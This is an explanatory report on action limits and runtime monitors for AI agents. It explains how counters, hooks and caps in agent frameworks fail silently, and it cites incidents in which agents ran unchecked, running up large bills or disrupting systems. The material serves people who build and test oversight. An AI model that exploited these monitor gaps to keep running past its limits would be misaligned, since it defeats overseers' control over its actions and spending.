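# Action limits and runtime monitors on AI agents that fail silently

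## What is an action limit on an AI agent, and when does it fail silently?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. An action limit caps the number of actions in a run. Software counts the actions and, when the count reaches the limit, stops the agent or refuses further actions. An action limit is one of the simplest runtime monitors, which are programs that observe an agent while it runs and can raise an alarm or intervene.

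An action limit fails silently when it stops working but its reported status doesn't show this. For example, its count may freeze, restart from zero or miss some actions while the system still displays the limit as active.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it needs a program called a harness. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, such as a file editor or a web search. The model returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls, which are requests to use a tool. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness executes the tool call, appends the output to the text it sent before, and queries the model again. It repeats this until the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call.

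Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes an agent asked to fix the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests in its first response, and three fail. In its second response it reads two files, in its third it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and in its fourth it reports success in plain text. A turn is one model response together with all the tool calls it requests, so the job took four turns but five tool calls, if each file read counts separately. Anthropic's cap on turns doesn't count the final text-only turn, so a cap of two would have stopped this agent just before the edit.

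Companies use the word "turn" differently. GitHub's *The agent loop* ties each pass of the loop to exactly one model call, which fits Anthropic's usage. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the agent's answer, and notes that this could include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of 200 turns therefore means little unless "turn" is defined.

### Why ceilings exist

The loop ends when the model returns a response without a tool call, but nothing guarantees that it will, and an open-ended request may take a long time. Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit on turns or spending unless the developer adds one. Long runs used to stop by accident, because they eventually filled the limited space a model has for text. Codex now avoids this through compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue.

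In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that analyses source code, without running it, to find places where an agent could loop endlessly. It flagged 74 places in 6,549 Python agent projects, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. One was a planner that requests a plan from a model and retries until the plan is usable. The code discards the errors and doesn't cap the retries, so the loop continues for as long as the model returns malformed plans. In 65 of the 68 cases, the expected result was runaway spending on model calls. These findings show that endless loops are possible, which is weaker evidence than observing one. The count of 47 projects is probably too low, since a comparison with two other methods found seven cases that the program had missed.

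Reported losses vary widely. *SPOQ* (2026), a study of coding agents working in teams, mentions a runaway agent that used about $15 in tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) before anyone noticed. Albergotti (2026) writes in *AI makes mistakes, too* that he returned from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, sometimes more than 20 times a day. His coding agent had been reviewing the same data over and over on a computer he was not checking. He had never limited the automatic top-ups, and the bill came to just under $500.

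Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a much larger case from Help Net Security's coverage of a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. An accounting agent found a corrupted value in a ledger and made more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour trying to correct it. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. At that average rate of more than 250 calls a minute, a working limit of 200 calls would have ended the run in under a minute.

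Unattended agents can also do damage that never appears on a bill. *AI agents behaving badly*, by the British accountancy body ICAEW, cites a Financial Times report that an engineer at Amazon's cloud division let the company's coding assistant, Kiro, try to resolve an issue by itself in December 2025, and that Kiro disrupted a cost-tracking system for 13 hours. Amazon disputed the account and blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with manual work. In either case, an action limit might not have helped, because it only caps how many actions an agent can take before a person has to check again, and one badly chosen action can be enough to do the damage.

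### The six steps of a limit

A person sets an action limit as a number in a configuration file. Enforcing it takes six steps, and the last happens only if the first five have worked.

1. An action occurs. The model requests a tool call, and the harness or the model's provider carries it out.
2. The event reaches the counter, which means that the code that carried out the call has notified the code that counts.
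3. The counter adds one.
4. The harness stores the new value where the next pass of the loop will find it, in memory, in a file or in a database.
5. The harness compares the stored value with the ceiling.
6. At the ceiling, the harness stops the agent. The toolkit described in OpenAI's *Running agents*, which counts turns, does this by raising an error that ends the run, unless the developer has supplied another way to finish.

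People read the status report, which is separate from this chain. It might be a line on a dashboard, such as "Action limit: on, 200 calls per run". No step of the chain depends on that line. In its simplest form, the line doesn't depend on the chain either, because the program that draws the screen only looks up the setting, finds a limit of 200 switched on, and displays it. The line accurately shows that somebody configured a limit, but a reader will naturally take it to mean that the limit works, which the program hasn't checked.

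A fault in any of the six steps leaves such a line unchanged. At the first step, one tool call may run a script that starts a hundred more operations, but the counter adds only one. At the second, actions may take a route the counter does not cover. Codex, for example, offers the model some tools provided by the harness, some that come with OpenAI's programming interface and some that users attach from outside servers. A counter on one of these routes would miss calls on the others. At later steps, the addition may fail, or the harness may store the new value in one place and read an old one from another. The comparison may use the wrong ceiling or not run at all. Even if the comparison is correct, the order to stop may not reach the process doing the work.

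A more informative status report shows the count itself. Camunda's *Detect off-rail agents*, a guide from a maker of workflow software, describes a report that tracks an agent's model calls against the configured maximum and warns people when the agent gets close. A similar display for tool calls would expose a broken comparison or a broken stop, because the count would rise past 200 while the agent kept working. It would help much less with faults earlier in the chain. Those faults make the count too low, and the display uses the same count as the comparison, so the warning never appears and the agent seems to have plenty of calls left.

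Hou and colleagues had a related difficulty with source code. Their program could not simply search for a limit near each loop, because a limit can be present but disabled, ineffective or bypassed. For instance, a cap on turns inside a nested agent does not stop an outer loop from restarting that agent. These gaps exist from the day the software goes into use, but a limit can also work for months and then stop working. A status line that displays the setting will look the same in both cases.

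### An agent at four calls a minute

*Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a study of attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, allowed each run 400 tool calls, 100 model calls and 2,100 seconds. Suppose another harness limits each run to 200 tool calls, and its agent averages 4 calls a minute. If the counter works, the harness stops the agent after about 200 / 4 = 50 minutes. The exact time may differ because the calls are unevenly paced. The run could also exceed the limit if the harness checks the count only between turns, since a turn with eight calls could take the total from 197 to 205.

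If the counter freezes at 40 ten minutes in, every later check compares 40 with the limit of 200 and allows the agent to continue.

| Time into the run | Calls made if nothing stops the agent | Working counter | Frozen counter | Status line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40 | 40 | 40 | Limit on, 200 calls |
| 30 minutes | 120 | 120 | 40 | Limit on, 200 calls |
| 50 minutes | 200 | 200, agent stopped | 40, agent continues | Limit on, 200 calls |
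| 8 hours | 1,920 | 200, agent stopped | 40, agent continues | Limit on, 200 calls |

The limit will never end the second run, which continues until the model finishes, the money runs out or a person steps in. Someone who knew the agent's usual pace might become suspicious after an hour, but the line about the limit would give them no reason to.

The frozen counter also does no harm in a run that finishes within 50 minutes. If most of the agent's jobs take half an hour, the counter could stay frozen for weeks without changing how any job ends. A long record of uneventful runs is therefore poor evidence that the limit works.

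### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a system, has terms for these stages. The standard source, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. It is dormant until it produces an error and active from then on.

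In the example, the fault might be a defect in the code that saves the count, dormant until an unusual condition triggers it at minute 10. From the next call onward, the system contains an error, a stored count of 40 when the true count is 41 and rising. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent while it is present but undetected. This one stays latent because nothing in the example detects the wrong count. For about 40 minutes the error doesn't affect the run, because a correct count would also have allowed those calls. The failure occurs when the run passes 200 calls and the agent continues.

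When the limit failed depends on what counts as the system. The limit as a whole, which is supposed to stop runs at 200 calls, failed at minute 50, but its counter, which is supposed to supply a correct number, had already failed at minute 10. The taxonomy allows both descriptions because a component's failure counts as a fault in the larger system that contains it. The earlier time is more useful to people who maintain limits, because they have until minute 50 to repair the counter before any run exceeds the ceiling.

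Avižienis and colleagues also judge a failure by what the system was meant to do, even if the written specification says something different. If an operator wants at most 200 tool calls but sets a ceiling of 200 turns, the limit may follow its specification and still allow more than 200 calls. Avižienis and colleagues would place the fault in the specification.

Failures also differ in whether anyone is warned. In the taxonomy, a failure is signalled when a mechanism checks the delivered service, detects the loss and issues a warning. Otherwise it is unsignalled, which this report calls silent. The checking mechanism can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by giving no warning during a real loss. A status line that only displays a setting is not a checking mechanism, because it checks nothing.

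Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean something else. For them, a system fails silently when it delivers no service, as when a computer in a network stops sending messages. A fail-silent system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all of this kind, so it gives either correct output or none. Designers of distributed systems often want this property because other machines can notice that an expected message is missing and work around it, whereas wrong values can mislead every machine that relies on them.

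By that standard the frozen counter is not silent, because it supplies the number 40 at every comparison. Avižienis and colleagues would class this as a halt failure with stuck output, and they call a system that fails only in this way fail-passive. A fail-silent counter would supply either the right number or no number, and the harness can detect a missing number. The designer then has to decide whether the harness should allow the next action (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

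## How do current agent frameworks count and cap actions?

Developers can write their own action limits, but many agent frameworks (libraries that supply most of the harness) include limits that only need a number. These limits may count model calls, tool calls, turns or tokens. Some reset with every run, while others carry the count over. They also differ in what happens when the limit is reached. For example, LangChain's limit on tool calls doesn't end the run by default.

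### Model calls in LangChain

LangChain is an open-source framework that lets developers extend the agent loop with middleware, code that runs at fixed points in each pass. One piece of middleware, documented in LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware*, caps the number of calls to the model. Releasebot's *LangChain Updates & Release Notes* dates LangChain version 1.5.2 to 18 November 2026.

The harness checks the count before each model call and raises it afterwards. In Supermodel Tools' *model_call_limit.py*, a copy of the code from February 2026, a run reaches the limit when the count equals the ceiling. With a ceiling of 5, the fifth call goes ahead because the count is still 4. The count is then 5, so the harness stops the run before a sixth call.

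A developer can set a limit for each run, each thread or both. A run is one invocation of the agent, from a user's message to the reply. A thread is a whole conversation, which may contain many runs under one identifier. LangChain's example allows 5 model calls per run and 10 per thread. If the agent uses 4 calls to answer each of the user's first two messages, the thread count is 8 when the third message arrives. The run count starts again at zero, but the agent can make only 2 more calls in the rest of the conversation.

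LangChain keeps the thread count and the run count in the agent's state, the working data that middleware can read and change. Only the thread count carries over between runs. A checkpointer, a component that saves the state, restores the thread count when the next run starts but leaves out the run count, which the code marks as untracked. LangChain therefore lists a checkpointer as a requirement for thread limits on tool calls.

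When a run reaches its limit, the default behaviour is "end". The harness ends the run and inserts an artificial message in place of the model's, explaining that the run exceeded its limit. The alternative, "error", raises an exception for the developer's code to handle.

### Tool calls in LangChain

LangChain's `ToolCallLimitMiddleware` also has thread and run limits, but it counts tool calls. A developer can cap all tools together or one tool by name, and the middleware keeps a separate count for each. For example, an agent could be limited to 20 calls in total, of which at most 5 may be searches.

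The count rises when the model requests a call, before the tool runs. In Supermodel Tools' *after_model()*, another copy from February 2026, the middleware sorts the requested calls after each model response into those that fit under the limit and those that don't. Allowed calls raise both the run count and the thread count, while blocked calls raise only the run count, because the model attempted them in this run.

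Suppose the limits are 10 calls per run and 40 per thread, the counts stand at 8 and 28, and the model requests 5 calls at once. The middleware allows 2 and blocks 3. The thread count rises to 30 because it includes only the allowed calls, while the run count rises to 13 because it also includes the blocked ones. A run count of 13 against a limit of 10 is therefore normal, though on a dashboard it would look as if the limit had failed to stop the agent.

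The middleware counts requests, so a failed tool call uses as much of the allowance as a successful one. Retries don't count toward the limit. LangChain's separate retry middleware repeats a failed tool call up to twice by default without going back to the model, so one counted call can reach an outside service three times.

The JavaScript version instead counts tool calls from the message history, at least as LangChain's *toolCallLimitMiddleware* described it in May 2026. The thread count includes every tool call in the history, and the run count includes only those after the last user message.

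### "Continue", "error" and "end"

The tool-call limit has three exit behaviours. Under "continue", the default, the middleware blocks calls over the limit and sends the model an error message for each. The model can still use tools that have not reached their limits, and it determines when the run ends.

The "continue" behavior suits a cap on one expensive tool. An agent that has used its 5 searches can still write an answer from what it found, whereas a hard stop would discard that work. "Continue" is much less suitable as protection against a runaway loop. The model may respond to the error by requesting the same tool again, and each request uses another model call, which the tool-call limit doesn't cap. A developer who relies on "continue" also needs a limit on model calls to ensure that the run ends.

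Under "error", the middleware raises an exception and the run stops. Under "end", the middleware adds a message for each call over the limit and a closing message that explains why the agent stopped, then ends the run. Both settings stop the agent before any tool from that response starts, so even calls within the limit don't run. In the example with 5 requests and room for 2, "continue" would run 2 of them, while "error" and "end" would run none.

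LangChain changed how "end" works during 2026. In the February code, it worked only if the model had requested a single call, and it raised a "not implemented" error if other calls were pending. LangChain's November reference documentation describes the newer behaviour, in which the harness skips the other pending calls and notifies the model, but the user guide that month still described the older behaviour. The reference documentation is probably more accurate for version 1.5.2 because it closely follows the comments in the code, but a developer who depends on "end" with parallel calls should test it.

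With LangChain's default exit behaviours, reaching the model-call limit ends the run, but reaching the tool-call limit doesn't.

### Turns in the OpenAI Agents SDK

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the `max_turns` setting caps passes through the loop. In each pass, the runner (the toolkit's harness) calls the model once, which uses one turn whether the model requests no tools or twenty. If the model hands the conversation to another agent, the loop makes another pass, and the same cap covers every agent in the run. The cap applies to a single run, so a follow-up message starts a new run with a new allowance.

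OpenAI's toolkit counts the final answer as a turn, but Anthropic's does not. With Anthropic's toolkit, a cap of three turns would be enough for an agent that fixes failing tests in its first three responses and reports success in its fourth. With OpenAI's, the same cap would end the run with an error after the agent had fixed the tests but before it could report success.

As of February 2026, OpenAI's guide also describes a handler that a developer can supply to replace this error. The handler returns a prepared answer, such as a sentence telling the user that the agent could not finish within the turn limit, and the developer chooses whether to keep that answer in the conversation history. The program that started the run then receives a normal final output. This is friendlier to users, but software that checks for the exception will no longer detect it, so the developer needs to record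 the event another way.

### Tool calls that the provider runs

The limits described so far rely on counts kept in the developer's harness, but some tools run outside it. OpenAI's Responses API, which programs use to request output from OpenAI's models, offers built-in tools such as web search and file search. OpenAI can run several of these tool calls while producing one response, and the harness carries out none of them.

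OpenAI's documentation from July 2026 defines `max_tool_calls` as the maximum number of calls to built-in tools that it will process in a response. The limit applies to all built-in tools together, but not to functions that the developer's own code executes. Because each response has its own limit, a harness that sends 10 requests, each with a limit of 5, permits up to 50 built-in calls over the whole run.

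OpenAI does this counting on its own servers, so developers can't inspect the code. Llama Stack, an open-source project with a compatible interface, shows one way such a limit can work. In the copy of its code on git.kvant.cloud, the server keeps a running total and compares it with the ceiling before each call. Once the total reaches the ceiling, the server skips the call and gives the model a message saying so. Llama Stack's total also includes calls to tools that users attach from outside servers, so it may count a slightly different set of actions than OpenAI's does. OpenAI's limit may not always hold. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained of runs with more than 100 searches under a ceiling of 5.

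### Token budgets in Strands Agents

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services, lets developers cap turns, output tokens and total tokens. Its August 2026 reference documentation, *strands.types.agent*, defines a turn as one pass of the agent loop. To check the limits, the toolkit uses the loop and token counts it already records for the current invocation, so it doesn't keep a separate counter. These counts restart each time someone invokes the agent.

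Strands Agents checks all limits at the top of the loop, before each model call. This makes the cap on turns exact, so a ceiling of 5 allows five model calls. The token limits are soft caps that a run can exceed, because the harness receives usage figures only after the model has finished each response.

The harness checks the budget only after running any tools that the response requested. This keeps the conversation history valid, so the developer can raise the budget and invoke the agent again. However, a response that exceeds the budget can still lead to file edits or purchases before the run stops.

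The total-token count grows faster than people may expect, because each model call takes the earlier conversation as input and the harness counts that text again. If a run starts with 1,000 tokens of input, and each call adds a 200-token response and a 300-token tool result, the input grows by 500 tokens per call.

| Model call | Input tokens | Output tokens | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
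| 2 | 1,500 | 200 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 200 | 5,100 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 200 | 7,800 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 200 | 11,000 |

If the budget is 10,000 total tokens and the agent has used 7,800 before call 5, the check lets it continue, and call 5 takes the run 1,000 tokens over budget. If the fifth response requests a tool, Strands runs the tool, stops before call 6 and returns a stop reason that names the token limit. If the fifth response is the final answer, the loop ends normally without another check, and the stop reason doesn't show that the run went over budget.

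One of the toolkit's examples sets limits of 10,000 total tokens and 5 turns. In the run above, both limits would trip at the same check. Strands reports only one reason for stopping, prioritizing turns, then total tokens, then output tokens, so the developer would learn only about the turn limit. Raising that limit alone would not help, because the token limit would still stop the agent at the same point.

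A developer can reduce the overshoot by also setting the provider's cap on the length of a single response. With an output budget of 2,000 tokens and a cap of 500 per response, a run that has used 1,999 can reach at most 2,499. However, a response cut off at the provider's cap ends the loop with an error, since the model can't continue from a partial response.

None of these three limits counts tool calls. Strands provides sample code that developers can add to the loop to count calls within one invocation. Classmethod's *How to detect and stop Strands Agents* tried this code with version 1.19.0.

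### Converting between units

A limit in one unit implies a limit in another only if the agent works predictably. Ten turns allow 10 tool calls if the model requests one per turn, but 60 if it requests 6 in parallel each turn.

An agent that makes more tool calls per turn can use fewer tokens. If two agents each make 60 tool calls, both start with 1,000 tokens of input, and each result adds 300 more. The first makes 6 calls per turn for 10 turns, and its input totals 91,000 tokens, ignoring the text the model writes. The second makes one call per turn for 60 turns and rereads its growing history each time, so its input totals 591,000 tokens. A cap of 10 turns would let the first agent finish but stop the second after 10 calls. A budget of 100,000 tokens would also let only the first finish, while a cap of 60 tool calls would let both finish.

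Operators therefore need to choose the unit closest to what they want to restrict. Tokens most closely track spending, and tool calls most closely track the agent's effects on other systems. But a cap on tool calls doesn't bound the harm an agent can do, because a single call can have many effects. One shell call in OpenAI's *Create a model response* can carry a list of commands, and one call to the delete tool in LangChain's Deep Agents package can remove a whole directory.

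| Limit | Unit | When the count rises | Where the count is kept | When the check happens | At the ceiling | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain `ModelCallLimitMiddleware` | Model calls per run or thread | After each model call | Agent state; only the thread count survives the run | Before each model call | Ends the run (default) or raises an error | 1.5.2, November 2026; code details from February 2026 |
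| LangChain `ToolCallLimitMiddleware` | Tool calls per run or thread, for all tools or one | When the model requests them | Agent state; only the thread count survives the run | After each model response, before the tools run | Blocks the excess calls and continues (default), raises an error or ends the run | 1.5.2, November 2026; code details from February 2026 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK `max_turns` | Turns per run | Once per pass of the loop | In the runner, for one run | On each pass of the loop | Raises an error or returns a prepared answer | February 2026 |
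| OpenAI Responses API `max_tool_calls` | Built-in tool calls per response | As OpenAI processes the calls | On OpenAI's servers | While OpenAI produces the response | OpenAI processes no more built-in calls | July 2026 |
| Strands Agents turn limit | Turns per invocation | Once per pass of the loop | Metrics for the current invocation | Before each model call | Stops and names the limit | August 2026 |
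| Strands Agents token limits | Output or total tokens per invocation | After each model response | Metrics for the current invocation | Before each model call | Stops and names the limit, possibly over budget | August 2026 |

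## How can a count go wrong while everything looks normal?

A limit can fail at any of the six steps between the agent's action and the order to stop. Some faults keep the count too low, so it never reaches the ceiling. Others leave the count correct but break the comparison or the stop.

| Step that breaks | Fault | What happens to the stored count |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Some actions fall outside the counted scope | Rises too slowly |
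| Delivery | The counting code never runs | Freezes |
| Addition | Parallel calls overwrite each other's updates | Rises too slowly |
| Storage | The new value never reaches the file or database | Freezes |
| Storage | The software starts again from zero | Drops |
| Comparison | The software accepts the limit but doesn't apply it | Passes the ceiling, if a count exists at all |
| Comparison | The test can never come out true | Passes the ceiling, or stops being a number |
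| Stop | Nothing obeys the order to stop | Passes the ceiling |

Many of the documented cases involve hooks, which are scripts that a harness runs at fixed points, such as before each action. Users can add hooks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Most of the hooks in these cases were meant to block forbidden actions, but a counter written as a hook would rely on the same mechanism.

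### Actions outside the counted scope

A counter can correctly count every action it covers and still miss much of what an agent does. Suppose a developer caps the tool `web_search` at 5 calls, and a colleague later adds a second tool, `news_search`. The cap still works on `web_search`, but the agent can now make any number of news searches, even though nobody has changed the limit's settings.

Filters can cause the same problem. Claude Code users write a filter to choose which tools trigger a hook. If the filter doesn't match, according to Anthropic, Claude Code skips the hook and the tool call proceeds. The filters are also case-sensitive, as Mercer, in *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?*, points out, so a hook meant for the tool `Bash` would never run if the user typed `bash`. (Todd Mercer is a pen name for staff at Aident, a company that sells tools for agents.)

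*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compared the records of runtime controls with those of the operating system, and measured how far each control is limited to checking actions that pass through it.

### Events that never reach the counter

Mercer, citing issue 81458 in Claude Code's issue tracker, describes a session in which eleven hooks missed 6,865 invocations. The cause was a space in the name of a project folder. If a hook's script is at `/home/ana/My Project/guard.sh` and the user hasn't put the path in quotation marks, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) treats the space as the end of the program's name. It tries to run `/home/ana/My`, finds nothing there, and returns an error code that Claude Code doesn't treat as a reason to block the action.

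If all eleven hooks should have run before every action, 6,865 missed invocations correspond to about 624 actions, more than three times a limit of 200. The obvious checks would not have revealed the fault, since Mercer notes that an affected hook still appears in Claude Code's list of configured hooks and its script works when the user runs it by hand.

A bug in the script can have the same effect. In *Your Claude Code hooks probably fail open*, the developer redpa describes making a typo in a hook meant to block destructive commands. The hook crashed on startup, and Claude Code ran the commands without a warning.

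Hooks can also work for a while and then stop. Theory Delta's *Claude Code hooks fire unreliably* (2026), an unsigned list of known problems, cites a session in which hooks from a plugin (an add-on package) ran 347 times before a compaction and never after it. A counter that relied on such a hook would stop increasing at the compaction. Compaction happens only when the conversation grows long, so a short test would miss this fault, and the limit would fail in long runs, which are the most likely to need one.

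In August 2026, a user of Cursor's command-line version on Windows reported that none of the hooks in their personal settings ran, including several set to fail closed. According to *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, the agent read the protected files, even though the hook's command correctly returned a refusal when the user gave it the same kind of input by hand. Cursor may apply the fail-closed setting only after it tries to run a hook, in which case the setting can't help when Cursor never tries.

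Other delivery faults affect only some actions. Cursor gives a hook script the entire content of the file that the agent wants to edit. According to *preToolUse hook fails with ENAMETOOLONG for large files*, a large file makes this input too long for the operating system to pass to a new program, so the script never starts. If the edit still goes ahead, a counter in that script would include edits to small files but miss edits to large ones.

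A partial loss is harder to notice than a frozen count because the number keeps rising. Mercer mentions an anecdotal Reddit report of a plugin that lost roughly 45% of its hook activations. At that rate, a counter would record about 55 of every 100 actions, so a limit of 200 would stop the agent after about 364 actions (200 / 0.55).

### Updates lost between parallel calls

To add one to a stored count, the software reads the old value, adds one and writes the result. This is safe if each call finishes all three steps before the next begins, but parallel calls can overlap.

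A count can end up too low through what database engineers call a lost update. Suppose the stored count is 7 and the model requests four tool calls at once, each of which updates the count itself. All four read 7 before any of them writes, so each adds one and writes 8. The agent has now made 11 calls, but the count is 8.

If every batch of four calls adds only one to the count, a ceiling of 200 admits 800 calls. An agent that makes one batch per minute would reach the ceiling after 200 minutes instead of 50. The displayed count would rise by one each minute, so the counter would appear to be working and the agent would appear to be slow.

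Losing three updates out of four is the worst case for batches of four. If three of the four are recorded on average, a limit of 200 allows about 200 / 0.75 = 267 calls. The number of lost updates depends on small differences in timing, so the same job can produce different counts on different days. A test that makes one call at a time will never reveal the fault.

A similar timing problem does much less damage. If the count is correctly 199 and four calls all check it before any adds to it, all four go ahead. If no updates are lost, the count is then 203 and the harness stops the agent. The run exceeds its limit by three calls, however long it has lasted, whereas lost updates accumulate from the first batch onward.

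Developers can prevent lost updates by making the addition indivisible, so that no other call can read the count until the new value is in place. Many databases offer this as a single operation. Developers can also count a whole batch in one place, as LangChain's tool-call middleware does. But if several agents share one count, their batches can still overlap, so that count needs an indivisible addition too.

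### Values that never get saved

A counter can also run, add correctly and then fail to save the result. The next call reads the old value and adds one again, so the count stays where it was.

In *Hooks intermittently non-functional on Windows*, a user of a March 2026 version of Cursor describes hooks that failed in this way. Cursor's log showed every hook finishing with exit code 0, which means success, but the hooks had produced no output and saved none of their files. The user traced this to the project folder's path, which Cursor supplied as `/c:/Users/...`. Windows doesn't accept the leading slash, so each script built an invalid path and failed to write its files, without raising an error. After the user changed how the scripts built their paths, the hooks saved their records consistently, which supports the diagnosis.

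These hooks kept evidence and activity records. A counter that used the same path would have reported success after every action while its stored value never changed.

Another problem had hidden the path problem. Earlier, the user had edited the hook settings during a session, and all the hooks had stopped running. Four restarts didn't fix them, but changing how Cursor launched the scripts did. The failed writes became visible only after that. Anyone who repairs one step of a limit therefore needs to test the whole chain again, since a later step may already have been broken.

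### Counts that restart from zero

In *Max_tool_calls exceeded*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports setting `max_tool_calls` to 10 and getting a response with 18 completed web searches. The stored response shows the order of events:

1. The model completed 8 searches.
2. The conversation reached the user's threshold of 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI's server compacted it.
3. The model completed 10 more searches.
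4. It began another search, which never finished.

The user infers that the compaction reset the count. This is consistent with what happened afterward, when the limit seems to have worked normally, allowing exactly 10 searches and stopping the next. Another response in the same chain of requests also stopped after 10. But the user can't see OpenAI's counter and had not yet tried to reproduce the fault. Whatever the cause, all 18 searches belonged to one response, and OpenAI defines the limit as a maximum per response.

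If each compaction resets the count, a ceiling of 10 allows up to 20 searches with one compaction and up to 30 with two. The user's run stopped at 18 because the compaction came after 8 searches. If the conversation had been compacted after every 8 searches, the count would never have reached 10 and the limit would not have stopped the run. The effective limit would then depend on how much text the searches return, since longer results fill the conversation faster and trigger more compactions.

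Saving and resuming a run creates a similar risk. mjschock (2025) proposed a change to OpenAI's Agents SDK that lets a developer pause a run while a person approves a tool call, save the run's state to a file and resume it later. In an automated code review, OpenAI's Codex warned that resumed runs in streaming mode, where output arrives piece by piece, would start their turn count at zero. mjschock replied that an earlier change had already fixed this by taking a resumed run's starting count from the saved state.

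A later automated review found that the saved state could be wrong. When the code created a saved state from a non-streaming run, it didn't copy the turn count, so the state contained a zero, which the resumed run would then restore. The reviewer pointed out that with a limit of one turn, an agent could pause after its first turn, resume and take another. The author fixed this too.

Both defects were in code under review, and no one in the discussion mentions encountering them in use. They would have been most serious for developers who asked for frequent approvals. With a cap of 10 turns and a pause for approval after every 6, the count would never have reached 10, so adding human approval, itself a safeguard, would have disabled the turn limit.

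### Limits that the software accepts but doesn't apply

Software can accept a limit without an error and then never apply it, for example because the setting's name is misspelt. Some programs reject settings they don't recognise, but others ignore them. If the correct name is `max_tool_calls`, a program that ignores unknown settings would accept `max_tool_call` and apply no limit.

The forum report of more than 100 searches under a ceiling of 5 may be a case of this, although the setting's name was correct. The user was running OpenAI's deep-research models, which search many sources and write a report. OpenAI's *deep research* guide describes `max_tool_calls` as controlling the total number of tool calls before the model returns a result, and as the main way to limit cost and delay with these models.

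Repeated resets are a less likely explanation, because reaching 100 searches with a ceiling of 5 would take at least 19 resets, and the request in *Max_tool_calls being ignored* doesn't turn compaction on. But the post gives only the total number of searches. A list of calls in order, like the one in the 18-search report, would show whether the model ever paused or stopped after a group of five.

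The two numbers may also refer to different things. The user counted completed "web search call" events, and according to OpenAI's guide, such a call can be a search, the opening of a page or a search for text within a page. If OpenAI's limit counted only searches, a run with 5 searches and 95 other steps would stay within it. The fault would then be a scope fault, but the limit would still contradict the guide, which describes it as covering all tool calls.

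### Comparisons that can never be true

One bad record can make a spending limit fail. Suppose a harness adds up the cost of an agent's calls and stops the run when the total is at least $5. After 30 calls the total is $1.20. The price of call 31 is missing, so the software records its cost as NaN ("not a number"), a special value for results with no numerical value, such as zero divided by zero.

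Adding anything to NaN gives NaN, so the total becomes NaN at call 31 and stays NaN for the rest of the run. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to any number. The test "is the total at least 5?" is therefore false at call 32 and every call after it.

The harness could prevent this by continuing only when the total is below 5, instead of stopping when the total is at least 5. The two tests agree for every ordinary number, but if the total is NaN, the harness stops under the first test and continues under the second.

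| Recorded total | Stop if the total is at least 5 | Continue only if the total is below 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | Continues | Continues |
| 5.10 | Stops | Stops |
| NaN | Continues | Stops |

Call counts are whole numbers, so they are less likely than costs to become NaN, but they can. In JavaScript, adding 1 to a missing value (`undefined`) gives NaN. If the program then saves the count in JSON, a common text format for data, JavaScript writes NaN as an empty value (`null`). Adding 1 to `null` gives 1, so the count restarts and the original fault is harder to trace.

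An equality check can fail even when the data is correct. Suppose the harness stops the agent when the count equals 200, and checks only between turns. If the count is 197 and the next turn contains eight calls, the count jumps to 205. Because the count only rises, no later check will find it at 200. The limit would still work in any run where a check found the count at exactly 200, so a test with one call per turn would pass.

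Mismatched units can make a spending limit much higher than the developer intended. If a developer enters 500, meaning cents, and the harness records costs in dollars, the run stops at $500 instead of $5. Most runs would finish long before reaching that limit, and the settings page would show 500, just as the developer entered it.

### Stop signals that nothing obeys

Even when the count and the comparison are correct, a limit fails if the order to stop has no effect. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a Cursor user describes a hook that returned a malformed reply when refusing a command. Cursor couldn't read the reply and ran the command. Cursor responded on the forum, "This is a real issue." The user suggested using a tool that always produces a valid reply, and asked Cursor to warn people when a hook returns invalid output.

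Theory Delta found a different fault in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, a hook can block an action by returning a particular exit code. In Theory Delta's tests of version 2.2.19, this blocked shell commands but none of the 19 calls to another tool. If Theory Delta's account is accurate, the result suggests a consistent fault, because one that struck half the time would have only about a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing all 19 failures. Someone who tested the hook only on shell commands would have concluded that it worked.

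A limit can also take effect too late. Claude Code can run hooks before or after an action, and Mercer notes that a hook that runs afterwards can't undo the action, so a limit enforced in that hook can at best prevent the next action.

Other code may also restart an agent after a limit stops it. For example, a program that retries after any error will retry when OpenAI's Agents SDK stops a run at its turn limit, and each new run gets the full number of turns. With a limit of 10 turns and five attempts, the agent can take 50 turns even though the limit works correctly in every run.

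### How people found these faults

| Case | How it came to light | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 18 searches under a ceiling of 10 | The user read the stored list of calls | One user's report, with no reply from OpenAI in the thread |
| Over 100 searches under a ceiling of 5 | The user counted events in the live output | One user's report, with no reply from OpenAI in the thread |
| Turn count lost on resuming a run | Automated code review | The contributor who wrote the code reported fixing it |
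| 6,865 missed hook invocations | The session recorded an error each time | Second-hand account of a user's issue |
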